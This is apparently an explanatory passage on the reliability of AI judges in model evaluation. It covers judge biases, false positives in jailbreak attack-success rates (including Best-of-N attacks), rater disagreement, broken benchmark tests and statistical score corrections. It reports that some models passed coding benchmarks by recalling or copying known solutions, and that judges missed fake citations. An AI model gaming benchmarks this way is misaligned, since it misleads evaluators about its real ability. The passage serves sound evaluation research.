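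The direction of length bias varied between judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 favoured answers padded with filler, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter version, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a judge favours longer answers.

The order of two answers still affects the verdicts of judges much newer than those Zheng and colleagues tested. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) swapped the order of 500 pairs of different answers. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same verdict both times for 87% of the pairs and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for 80%. Soumik calls position bias negligible, but he measured it with pairs of identical answers, where a judge can easily declare a tie. Zheng and colleagues' judges also passed that test, even though order strongly affected them when the answers differed slightly.

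### False authority and answers the judge can't check

Yin and colleagues also gave judges pairs of answers to factual questions, with invented citations and scholarly jargon added to the wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 79% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71% and Gemma 4 26B 51%, about the same as random guessing. Confident wording had much less effect, and all three judges got at least 92% of those pairs right.

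When Yin and colleagues warned the judges about false authority in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy rose to 91% and Gemma's to 75%. The warning contained no facts about the questions, so the invented citations must have caused many of the original errors. Others may have been ordinary factual mistakes.

A judge can also accept a wrong answer to a problem it can solve itself. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes did this when grading elementary maths problems. In 20 trials on maths questions, it accepted a wrong answer 14 times. Asking it to reason step by step lowered this to 6, and giving it a reference solution lowered it to 3. A judge that couldn't have produced the correct answer has even less to check the reply against. For the kettle question, the retailer can provide a reference by putting the shop's return policy in the prompt, but an evaluator testing a model on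 unsolved research problems has no reference solution to give.

### Preference for the judge's own model

GPT-4 may prefer its own answers because it is biased or because they are better. Zheng and colleagues compared language-model judges with people to separate these explanations. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 percentage points higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25 points higher, but GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. They considered the data too limited to establish a bias and couldn't rewrite an answer in another model's style without risking a change in quality.

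Soumik found that judges comparing answers by Gemini and Claude did not consistently prefer those from their own model family. Feuer and colleagues, however, cite research on "preference leakage" that found judges favour their own outputs and those of related models. Using a judge from a third developer is a sensible precaution, though it may still share stylistic preferences with one of the systems being tested.

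### Remedies can backfire

A common remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts differ. On 400 pairs from MT-Bench, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people from 63.5% to 68.2%. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing, it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 62%. Part of this loss comes from the scoring. A verdict that depends only on the order is right in one of the two orders, but a tie never counts as correct on LLMBar, even when it fairly reflects what the judge could tell.

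Step-by-step reasoning was safer in Soumik's tests, where it did not lower any of the five judges' accuracy and raised Claude Sonnet 4's on LLMBar from 74% to 87%. Combining it with a rubric and swapped orders gave the best results for three judges on MT-Bench but cut Llama 3.3's accuracy on LLMBar from 67% to 54%.

Yin and colleagues also had each judge review its own verdict for a named bias and then decide again. This improved the results in 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias. For false authority, however, warning the judge in advance worked better, correcting 62 of Claude Opus 4.6's 106 errors, while the review corrected 28. During the review, the judge often identified a citation as fake but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased.

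### When a judge is more lenient towards one system

If a judge has the same error rates on two systems, the measured gap between them shrinks but their order stays correct. Equal error rates are unlikely, though, because judges favor certain styles and different systems write differently.

Suppose assistants A and B are both right 50% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct answers from each. A's wrong answers have neat headings and refer confidently to shop policy, and the judge accepts 30% of them. B writes plainly, and the judge accepts 20% of its wrong answers. The judge therefore rejects 70% of A's wrong answers and 80% of B's, which means that its specificity is 0.7 for A and 0.8 for B. The expected scores are:

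A: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%

B: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55%

The judge's scores give A a 5-point lead that doesn't exist. With 5,000 questions per assistant, an unpaired 95% interval for the lead would run from about 3 to 7 points. Asking both assistants the same questions reduces the noise but doesn't remove the false lead.

The error can also reverse a ranking. If B's true accuracy were 54%, its expected score would be 57.8%, below the 60% for A, whose true accuracy is only 50%. B would need a true accuracy of 57% to match A's score.

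A single figure for the judge's overall accuracy would hide this problem, so people need to check a sample of answers from each assistant. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between specificities of 0.7 and 0.8, they would need about 290 wrong answers from each assistant. If an assistant is right half the time, that means checking roughly 580 of its answers, which is more than the 500 questions in the retailer's whole test.

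### What safety judges count as harmful

Safety tests often measure an *attack-success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which an attacker gets a harmful response. In these tests the judge counts failures, so its sensitivity is the probability that it flags a harmful response, and a false positive is a harmless response it flags.

Evaluators first have to decide what counts as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used a scale from 1 to 5. A clear refusal scored 1, and an indirect refusal or evasive answer scored 2. Anything from partial compliance upwards counted as harmful, even if the instructions would not work, so malicious code that fails to run could count as a successful attack. This rule suits a test of whether the model's safeguards hold, but evaluators measuring how much the model helps criminals should also check whether the code works.

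The study applied five attack methods to four open models and collected human labels for 6,642 responses. An automatic judge had flagged all of these as harmful, but people rated only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints 78% for the harmful share, but its counts and distribution of ratings imply the reverse.)

The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses from each combination of model and attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Their accuracy also depended on which model wrote the responses. When the attacker made the harmful request directly, one judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

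The "coin flip" result applies to difficult cases, because people labelled only responses that the first judge had flagged, which excluded most of the obvious refusals. Accuracy over all responses would probably be much higher, and the study can't show how many harmful responses the first judge missed. But the flagged responses determine a reported attack-success rate, so the large share of false positives among them is still a serious problem.

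Other safety judges have made errors in different directions. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a way to make audio-language models refuse harmful requests, and *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a study of safety weaknesses related to time and language, both compared their judges with people:

| | *SARSteer* | *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* |
|---|---|---|
| Responses checked | 500 | 270 |
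| Safe responses that the judge flagged | 43 of 314 (14%) | 10 of about 75 (13%) |
| Unsafe responses that the judge missed | 3 of 186 (2%) | 26 of about 195 (13%) |
| Unsafe share according to people | 37% | 72% |
| Unsafe share according to the judge | 45% | 66% |

The two judges had similar false-positive rates, yet one overstated the danger and the other understated it. The second judge missed more unsafe responses, and its sample contained more of them to miss. (The 3.7% and 9.6% that *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* gives as error rates are shares of all 270 responses, so the table uses rates worked out from its other figures.)

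*SARSteer* concludes that its judge, if anything, understates the new method's benefit. This would follow if the judge made the same errors with and without the method. But the judge tends to flag safe responses that mention a dangerous topic, and the method may change how often such responses occur. As with the retailer's two assistants, the judge's error rates need checking separately for each condition.

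### How repeated attacks exploit false positives

An attacker can try the same request many times, and evaluators usually count the attack as successful if the judge flags any of the responses. Each attempt therefore gives the judge another chance to produce a false positive. If a model always refuses but the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of refusals, and these errors are independent, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request with small random changes to the text. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful.

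This adjustment is rough because it ignores harmful responses that the judge missed. It can also be too severe when the judge has flagged several responses to the same request, since only one of them has to be harmful. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. They also offer a reduced test with the 41 requests that judges handled most reliably. Average accuracy rose to 70% on this test, but it leaves out the kinds of harm that judges are worst at recognising.

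### Do panels of judges solve the problem?

Several judges should be better than one if they make different mistakes, because the majority can outvote each judge's errors. With enough independent judges who are each usually right, the majority is almost always right.

Kohli tested this with nine judges from seven model families. Most of the items asked how two statements relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and the reference label was the majority view of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, a panel of k judges is worth about this many independent votes:

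k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

This is the same adjustment as the design effect for grouped questions. On MNLI, the main test, φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes.

| Test | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge | Prediction for nine independent judges |
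|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Choosing judges from different developers helped little. Their errors were almost as correlated as those of judges from the same developer, and each of the three most similar pairs contained judges from different developers. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges barely improved the results. Asking judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

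Ambiguous items could explain only part of this. People also disagreed about many of the items, but the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on those where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on RewardBench, which has definite right answers. All four tests require a choice from a short list, so the correlation may be different for longer, open-ended work.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a different panel of ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent votes, so treating the votes as independent would understate the variance of their average by a factor of 2.85. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found the same problem in safety judges, which agreed almost unanimously on some types of request and were consistently wrong about them.

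A panel is still safer than a judge picked at random when an evaluator lacks the human labels needed to find the best judge. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, 4.5 points below their majority vote. A panel also reduces random errors and the effect of individual models' quirks.

An evaluator might ask people to check only the items on which a panel of judges disagrees. On MNLI, that would be 681 of the 1,000 items, which include about 90% of the panel's errors. The other 29 errors were among the 319 items on which all nine judges agreed, where independent judges would almost never have been wrong. To find any of those errors, people would also have to check a sample of the unanimous verdicts.

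## Errors in human grades, answer keys and test programs

So far, we have counted a judge as wrong whenever it disagreed with a person or an answer key. But people make grading mistakes, answer keys contain errors, and test programs sometimes reject working code. If the retailer's staff misremember the return policy, they will mark down a judge that applies it correctly.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

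A high rate of agreement between two raters can mean very little when the property they are looking for is rare. Suppose two people review the same 1,000 outputs for harmful content. Each flags 50 of them (5%), and they give the same verdict on 940 (94%):

| | B flags | B does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| A flags | 20 | 30 |
| A does not flag | 30 | 920 |

Almost all the agreement is on outputs that both people considered harmless. Of the 80 outputs that at least one person flagged, both flagged only 20. Two people who each flagged 5% of the outputs at random would agree on 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.5% of them.

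*Cohen's kappa* measures how far agreement exceeds this chance level. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It depends heavily on how common the property is. If both people had flagged half the outputs and still agreed on 94%, kappa would be 0.88. Gwet's AC1 calculates chance agreement differently, as 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of outputs flagged, averaged over the two people. It gives 0.93 for the table above. Because these two reasonable coefficients differ so much, readers learn more from the four counts than from either coefficient.

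*MHSafeEval* (2026), a safety test for AI counsellors, compared its judge with two mental-health experts on 100 dialogues. Agreement ranged from 77.9% to 86.8% across the two experts and their consensus, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. The paper concludes that the judge aligns well with experts, partly because it caught at least 91.5% of the harmful responses. However, these figures together imply that it also flagged about half or more of the responses the experts considered harmless. Most of the sample was harmful, so these false alarms hardly lowered the agreement rate.

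Low kappas can also reflect real disagreement. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians graded the same 50 items for safety with a kappa of 0.47. The paper attributes the low kappa partly to how common one of the grades was, but AC1 was only slightly higher, at 0.50, so the uneven grades can't explain much of it. All four language-model judges in the study were more permissive than the stricter clinician.

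### Estimating each rater's errors without knowing the truth

When several people grade the same outputs, the simplest way to combine their verdicts is a majority vote, which gives a careless rater as much influence as a careful one. In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each rater is, even though nobody knows the true labels. For harmful and harmless outputs, it works like this:

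1. Guess the true labels. For each output, take the share of raters who flagged it as the initial probability that it is harmful.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate the overall share of harmful outputs and each rater's sensitivity and specificity for harm.
3. Recalculate the probability that each output is harmful, giving more weight to the verdicts of raters who now seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

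Suppose that the current estimates put the share of harmful outputs at 10%. Rater A has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95, while B and C each have a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.8. If only A flags an output, step 3 compares two products:

harmful: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0144

harmless: 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0288

The probability of harm is 0.0144 / (0.0144 + 0.0288), or 33%. If B and C flag an output and A does not, the same calculation gives 10%. A majority vote would call only the second output harmful, although the first is more likely to be harmful.

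The method assumes that raters make mistakes independently once the true label is given, so shared mistakes can badly distort its estimates. Suppose B and C learned the same wrong rule, so they always give the same verdict and are right 80% of the time. A works independently and is right 90% of the time. The method would estimate that B and C are always right and that A is right only 74% of the time, which is how often A agrees with them.

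The medical study had a similar imbalance. Its author also graded the 50 items and agreed with one clinician on 47 of them, so a majority vote of the three graders mostly reproduced the author's labels. The study therefore used the two clinicians' grades as its main references and the vote as a secondary one.

With right-or-wrong labels, the method needs at least three raters, because two raters' verdicts don't contain enough information to determine both error rates. It also treats all items with the same true label as equally hard. A later method called GLAD also estimates each item's difficulty.

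### When several grades are defensible

All of this assumes that each output has a true label. If the customer writes that she bought the kettle "about a month ago", and the shop's limit is 30 days, a grader could reasonably accept either a refund or a refusal. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where the context needed to settle the question is missing, from vagueness, where the concept itself is poorly defined, as with "stereotype". More careful raters would not fix either problem.

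Evaluators usually ask raters to choose a single grade, which hides the difference between a mistake and a defensible choice. Suppose human raters and an AI judge all consider both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable for a comment. When forced to choose, the humans pick "not toxic" 80% of the time and the judge picks "toxic" 80% of the time. The judge will agree with a human rater only 32% of the time, even though they have the same view of the comment.

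In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) propose asking raters for a *response set*, which contains every grade they consider reasonable, instead of forcing them to choose one. They tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. The judge chosen for its agreement with forced choices sometimes performed up to 31% worse than the judge chosen using response sets.

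*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier version of the paper, shows that the best judge can depend on whether raters would also have accepted another answer, which the evaluator never asked them. In a dataset of online comments, one option combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". If none of the people who chose it would also have accepted "toxic", Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the same filtering decisions as people on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. If 30% of them would have accepted "toxic", Mistral Small matched people on 84% and Claude on 55%. The usual agreement rate favoured Claude in both cases.

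That version also simulated the effect of having too few raters. Decisions based on one person's rating per item differed from those based on the whole population of raters for 30% of items. When raters also had a "maybe" option and were told to use it whenever both answers were reasonable, one rating per item worked as well for choosing a judge as three forced choices. These results come from artificial data, but a "maybe" option is easy to add.

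### How much experts disagree

Specialists disagree too, even on questions where mistakes could be fatal. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 responses that four language models gave to mental-health prompts. The psychiatrists had the same instructions and scored eight aspects of safety and quality. The intraclass correlation, here the share of the variation in ratings that reflects differences between responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the minimum of 0.40 that researchers usually want.

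The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm and least about ADHD. Some were consistently harsher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one put safety first, another cared more about keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised cultural context.

Jafari and colleagues argue that neither averaging grades nor adding raters can resolve such differences. That is right if the goal is a single correct grade. But an evaluator who wants to know how psychiatrists in general would rate a response can still find out by asking more of them, and three are far too few to show how common each approach is. Reporting the spread of grades would distinguish a response that everyone considers mediocre from one that half the experts consider dangerous.

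Low reliability can also come from the test material. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), eight to ten counselling experts rated each transcript of a simulated counselling session. On four scales, a single expert's rating had a reliability of 0.20 to 0.26. If the experts' errors were independent, averaging nine such ratings would raise this to about 0.7 or slightly higher. On a fifth scale, a single rating had a reliability of only 0.03. The simulated clients rarely resisted the counsellor's suggestions, so the experts had little chance to see the skill this scale was supposed to measure.

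A second group of experts may agree with the first less closely than a language model does. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found that a jury of models matched doctors' grades of diagnoses more closely than second panels of doctors did. However, the second panels rescored only 30 cases, and agreement with the first panels doesn't prove that the jury was right.

### Why a better judge can look worse

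Suppose human reference grades mark each answer right or wrong, and 90% of the grades are correct. If a judge's mistakes are independent of the reference's mistakes, a perfect judge will agree with the reference on 90% of items, and a judge that is 95% accurate will agree on 86%. Both agreement rates are lower than the judges' accuracy, but they rank the judges correctly.

The order can reverse when a judge shares the reference's mistakes. Take 1,000 replies, of which the reference labels 100 wrongly. Both judges make 30 mistakes on the other 900 replies. Judge A gets the 100 mislabelled replies right, while judge B repeats the human mistake on 80 of them:

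| | True accuracy | Agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 97% | 87% |
| Judge B | 89% | 95% |

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for wrong labels in benchmarks that test how well models predict which of several answers people prefer. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to score answers by predicted preference, agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It also ranked high on the leaderboard of one of these benchmarks, RewardBench 2. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to them, but they can't tell which from the answers alone.

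Reference errors are especially damaging when failures are rare. Suppose 500 of 10,000 outputs are harmful, and human reviewers catch 90% of these but wrongly flag 2% of the harmless ones. They flag 450 harmful outputs and 190 harmless ones. A perfect judge would flag only 450 of these 640 outputs, so its sensitivity to harm would appear to be 70%. Using that figure to correct the failure rate would introduce a new error.

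To check for this, an evaluator can ask new reviewers to settle the cases where the judge and the reference disagree, without telling them which verdict came from which. The reviewers should also check a sample of the cases where the two agree, as with a panel's unanimous verdicts.

### How wrong answer keys change a score

Answer keys and test programs give the same verdict every time, so repeating the test will never reveal their mistakes. Suppose 5% of the keys in a test reject every answer, including the correct one, and that these items are otherwise no harder than the rest:

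| True accuracy | Reported accuracy | Share of reported failures caused by the keys |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 31% |
| 96% | 91.2% | 55% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 83% |

The 3-point gap between the two best systems hardly changes. But one of them actually fails four times as often as the other, while the reported scores suggest it fails only 1.5 times as often. No system can score above 95%, so a buyer who requires 96% would reject even a perfect system.

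As models improve, wrong answer keys account for a growing share of their failures, from a small share for weak models to most for strong ones, and progress appears to stall.

### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

OpenAI suspected roughly this when the best scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug-fixing tasks, rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. For each task, the model gets a description of the bug and the code from before the fix. It succeeds only if its change passes hidden tests taken from the project's own fix. Three experts had reviewed each task before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

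OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of them:

- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded details that the description never mentioned. One required a function called `get_annotation`, so solutions that used any other name failed.
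- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 7 had various other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult, where bad tests are most likely. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Their tests must accept some solutions, since o3 regularly passed them, but they might also accept wrong ones.

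Bad tests also reward models that have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for, so a solution written from the description alone would probably have failed. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.

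OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew that recommendation after auditing it too. In the audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and they judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

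Some of these flaws raise scores rather than lower them. The engineers named weak tests, which let incomplete solutions pass, as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. Broken tasks aren't always impossible to pass, either. The best model had already passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, the broken tasks it passed make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

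A commenter in *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* had separately audited the whole set and found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. This is compatible with OpenAI's estimate, since weak tests don't make a task unsolvable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

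### Errors that experts missed in FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems with answers that a program can check, shows how long errors can survive expert review. Epoch AI's announcement of the benchmark, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

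After human reviewers had checked the problems, the share with errors was even higher, at 42% according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The benchmark had grown since 2024, so the two error rates don't cover exactly the same problems, but the original reviewers probably missed many errors. Even the first public sample problem once contained a meaningless formula, as its author confirms in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*.

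Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all the models scored higher on the corrected version but ranked in a similar order. The errors had therefore distorted estimates of the models' mathematical ability far more than judgments about which model was best.

### Using models' answers to find bad labels

Checking every item by hand takes a lot of work, so it helps to know which items to check first. Stronger models should match a correct key more often than weaker ones do, but they may match a wrong key less often because they are more likely to find the right answer.

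Land and Bikel turned this pattern into a score, using item response theory, which models the chance of success from a system's ability and an item's properties. They collected the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. After estimating each model's overall ability, they fitted two curves to the results for each item. One assumes that an extremely strong model would always match the key, and the other that it never would. The score is the difference in how well the curves fit:

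Δℓ = (log-likelihood if the strongest models never match) − (log-likelihood if they always match)

A curve has a higher log-likelihood when it makes the observed answers more probable, so a positive score means the key is suspect. Among the 200 most suspect items, excluding those with no clear answer, 95% had wrong labels. One benchmark's preferred answer on Japanese business etiquette was that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Other errors came from older datasets that the benchmark's creators copied without checking.

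The 95% needs some caution because GPT-5.4 combined the judgments of several strong models to decide which labels were wrong. If strong models share a misconception, the method will flag a correct key and the check will confirm the mistake. The method also misses many errors. Of the 874 items it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or had no clear answer. The same was true of 3% of the items it didn't flag, or roughly 500 more.

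A simpler method ranks items by how many of the ten best models disagree with the key. Of its top 200 items, 91.5% had wrong labels, compared with 81.5% for GLAD. With either ranking, people still need to examine the flagged items before changing anything, because deleting every item on which the best models disagree with the key would raise those models' scores even if all the keys were correct.

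## Correcting a score for the judge's errors

The retailer's judge gives a score of 60% to an assistant that is right only 50% of the time. If the retailer knows how often the judge accepts correct replies and rejects wrong ones, it can work back from 60% to 50%. To learn those rates, its staff have to grade a set of replies that the judge has also graded, called the *calibration set*. We assume the staff's grades are right. The staff could also estimate the assistant's accuracy from their grades alone, so a correction is only worthwhile if using the judge improves on that estimate.

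### The Rogan-Gladen correction

With θ for the true accuracy, q₁ for the judge's sensitivity and q₀ for its specificity, the earlier formula for the average judged score, p, can be rearranged as:

p = θ × (q₀ + q₁ − 1) + (1 − q₀)

The bracket is Youden's J. Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ̂ = (p̂ + q₀ − 1) / J

The numerator subtracts 1 − q₀, the score that an assistant with no correct replies would get from false positives. Dividing by J then undoes the shrinking of differences described earlier. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges.

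Suppose the staff grade 200 further replies, chosen at random, and find 100 correct and 100 wrong. The judge accepted 90 of the correct ones and rejected 70 of the wrong ones, so the estimates are q₁ = 0.9, q₀ = 0.7 and J = 0.6:

θ̂ = (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.50

If J is close to zero, the judge accepts wrong replies almost as often as correct ones, and a small error in the numerator becomes a large error in the result. The estimate can also come out below 0% or above 100%, in which case Lee and colleagues set it to 0% or 100%, respectively.

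### How uncertain the corrected score is

The correction uses three estimates, and each has its own sampling error. Small errors in p̂, q₀ and q₁ change θ̂ by 1/J, (1 − θ)/J and −θ/J times their size. Squaring these factors, multiplying each by the variance of its estimate and adding the results gives:

variance of θ̂ = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J²

Here n is the number of replies that only the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct replies in the calibration set. For the retailer:

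variance = (0.000480 + 0.000525 + 0.000225) / 0.36 ≈ 0.0034

The standard error is 5.8 points, so the 95% interval extends 11.5 points on either side of 50%. The uncorrected interval extended only 4.3 points on either side but was centred on the wrong value. Even with an unlimited supply of judged replies, the margin would still be 8.9 points, because the judge's error rates would still be estimated from 200 human grades.

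Lee and colleagues tested a slightly adjusted version of this interval in simulations with the same error rates, 1,000 judged answers and 200 calibration labels. The adjustment mainly adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each calibration count, which helps when counts are small. The simulations covered 21 true accuracies from 0% to 100%, with 10,000 repetitions of each. The corrected intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time at every accuracy tested. The uncorrected intervals almost never did, except at a few accuracies where the judge's two kinds of mistake roughly cancelled out.

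When the judge's mistakes do cancel, correcting the score makes it worse. If the assistant's true accuracy were 75%, the retailer's raw score would be unbiased with a standard error of 1.9 points, and the correction would raise that error to 5.3 points. The retailer couldn't know in advance that the mistakes would cancel, but the example shows that the correction removes bias by a method that adds variance.

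Lee and colleagues saw both effects when they ranked six models by how often people preferred their answers on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models. They split the data at random 100 times, using 10% of it for calibration. The table shows how often the estimated ranking matched the one from human votes exactly:

| Judge | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
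| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, with 40% of the data for calibration | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1 already ranked the models well, so with few labels the correction mostly added noise. With four times as many labels, it helped.

### When human grades alone are better

The retailer's 200 graded replies were a random sample, and half of them were correct. On their own, they give an estimate of 50% with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 points, and a margin of 6.9 points. The Rogan-Gladen correction gave a margin of 11.5 points, so the retailer could have obtained a much narrower interval by ignoring the judge.

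How good would the judge have to be for the correction to win? Assume an unlimited number of judged replies and a judge that is equally good at recognising correct and wrong ones, so that q₀ = q₁ = q. In a random calibration set of m replies, about θm are correct and (1 − θ)m are wrong. The variance of the corrected score then simplifies to:

q(1 − q) / [ m × (2q − 1)² ]

Human grades alone have a variance of θ(1 − θ)/m, which is largest at θ = 0.5, where it equals 1/(4m). This is where the judge has its best chance, and the correction wins if:

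4q(1 − q) < (2q − 1)²

The left side equals 1 − (2q − 1)², so the condition becomes (2q − 1)² > 1/2, or q > 0.854. A judge that is right less than about 85% of the time on each kind of reply can't beat human grades in this way, however many replies it grades. At q = 0.9, the correction beats human grades when the true accuracy is between 17% and 83%. Outside that range, human grades vary too little for the correction to beat them.

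Lee and colleagues measured seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons involving Alpaca-13B, an early open model. None met the general version of this condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1 mini failed on Chatbot Arena but met the condition on AlpacaEval, another test that compares answers. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a judge's result on one task will hold on another.

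The Chatbot Arena result is partly due to the judges having to predict users' votes. Users with different tastes can vote differently on the same pair of answers, so no judge can predict every vote. A judge can be more accurate on a task with clearer right answers.

### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the human grades only to measure the judge's error rates. It leaves out the staff's finding that half the sampled replies were correct, which is direct evidence about the assistant. *Prediction-powered inference* keeps that evidence and uses the judge's grades to improve on it.

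Write ȳ for the share of calibration replies that people graded correct, p̂_cal for the judge's score on those same replies, and p̂ for its score on the replies that people did not grade. The estimate is:

θ̂ = ȳ + w × (p̂ − p̂_cal)

If the staff drew an easy sample, both ȳ and p̂_cal will tend to be too high. The judge's score on the other replies, p̂, will then tend to be lower than p̂_cal, so the second term pulls the estimate down. When both sets are random samples from the same pool of replies, p̂ and p̂_cal are equal on average, so the second term adds no bias for any fixed weight w, even if the judge is very inaccurate.

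The weight does affect the variance:

variance = θ(1 − θ)/m + w² × p(1 − p) × (1/n + 1/m) − 2w × C/m

C is the covariance between the judge's verdict and the human grade on the same reply, which equals θ(1 − θ)J. This is a quadratic in w, and its lowest point is at:

w = [ n / (n + m) ] × C / [ p(1 − p) ]

For the retailer, C is 0.15 and p(1 − p) is 0.24. With 200 labelled replies and a separate 500 that only the judge graded, the best weight is 500/700 × 0.15/0.24, or about 0.45. All the methods give 50% on average except the raw score:

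| Method | Average estimate | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw score on 500 replies | 60% | 4.3 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 50% | 11.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference, w = 1 | 50% | 7.4 |
| 200 human grades alone | 50% | 6.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference, w = 0.45 | 50% | 5.9 |

The original form of the method sets w to 1, which gives this judge too much weight and does worse than the human grades alone. With the tuned weight, the judge's grades improve the estimate. If the 200 labelled replies had come from the original 500, the judge alone would have graded only 300, and the margin would be 6.1 points instead of 5.9.

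The tuned estimate has the same variance as the best weighted average of the human-only estimate and the Rogan-Gladen estimate. Here that average puts 73% of the weight on the human-only estimate. The weight on the Rogan-Gladen estimate would be larger with a better judge and zero with a useless one, so in large samples tuning can't do worse than ignoring the judge.

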